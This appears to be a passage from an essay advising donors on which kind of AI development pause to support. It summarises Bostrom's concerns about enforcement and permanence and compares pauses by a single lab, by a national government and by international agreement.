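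Bostrom's most lasting worries are that the power needed to enforce a pause could lead to a totalitarian government, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. Whoever controls AI might always prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom says they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They would accept a very long delay because they think its arrival means almost certain doom. A donor who puts the risk of doom at 10% should want a pause with a fixed end date that can be extended only by a vote.

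### Which kind of pause to support

The danger of these failures depends on who pauses and why. If one leading company gives up part of its lead to do extra safety work, no new authority has to enforce the pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A donor could pay evaluators to report publicly whether the company used the time well.

A government could impose a longer pause, but it might also keep the pause going too long. Bostrom thinks this is less likely if officials act for practical reasons than if a mass movement has turned the public against superintelligence itself. In theory, he would prefer a law that allowed AGI once it met safety standards, but he thinks those standards would be hard to define precisely. The donor could pay people to draft and test them now. This would be slower and less exciting than a public campaign, though politicians may need public pressure before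 they pass such a law.

An international ban could avoid the loopholes in a national one, but it would need the strongest enforcement and carry the greatest risk of becoming permanent. Bostrom describes a more limited agreement that might work if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. If nobody has tested the inspection methods by then, neither country will have much reason to trust the other.
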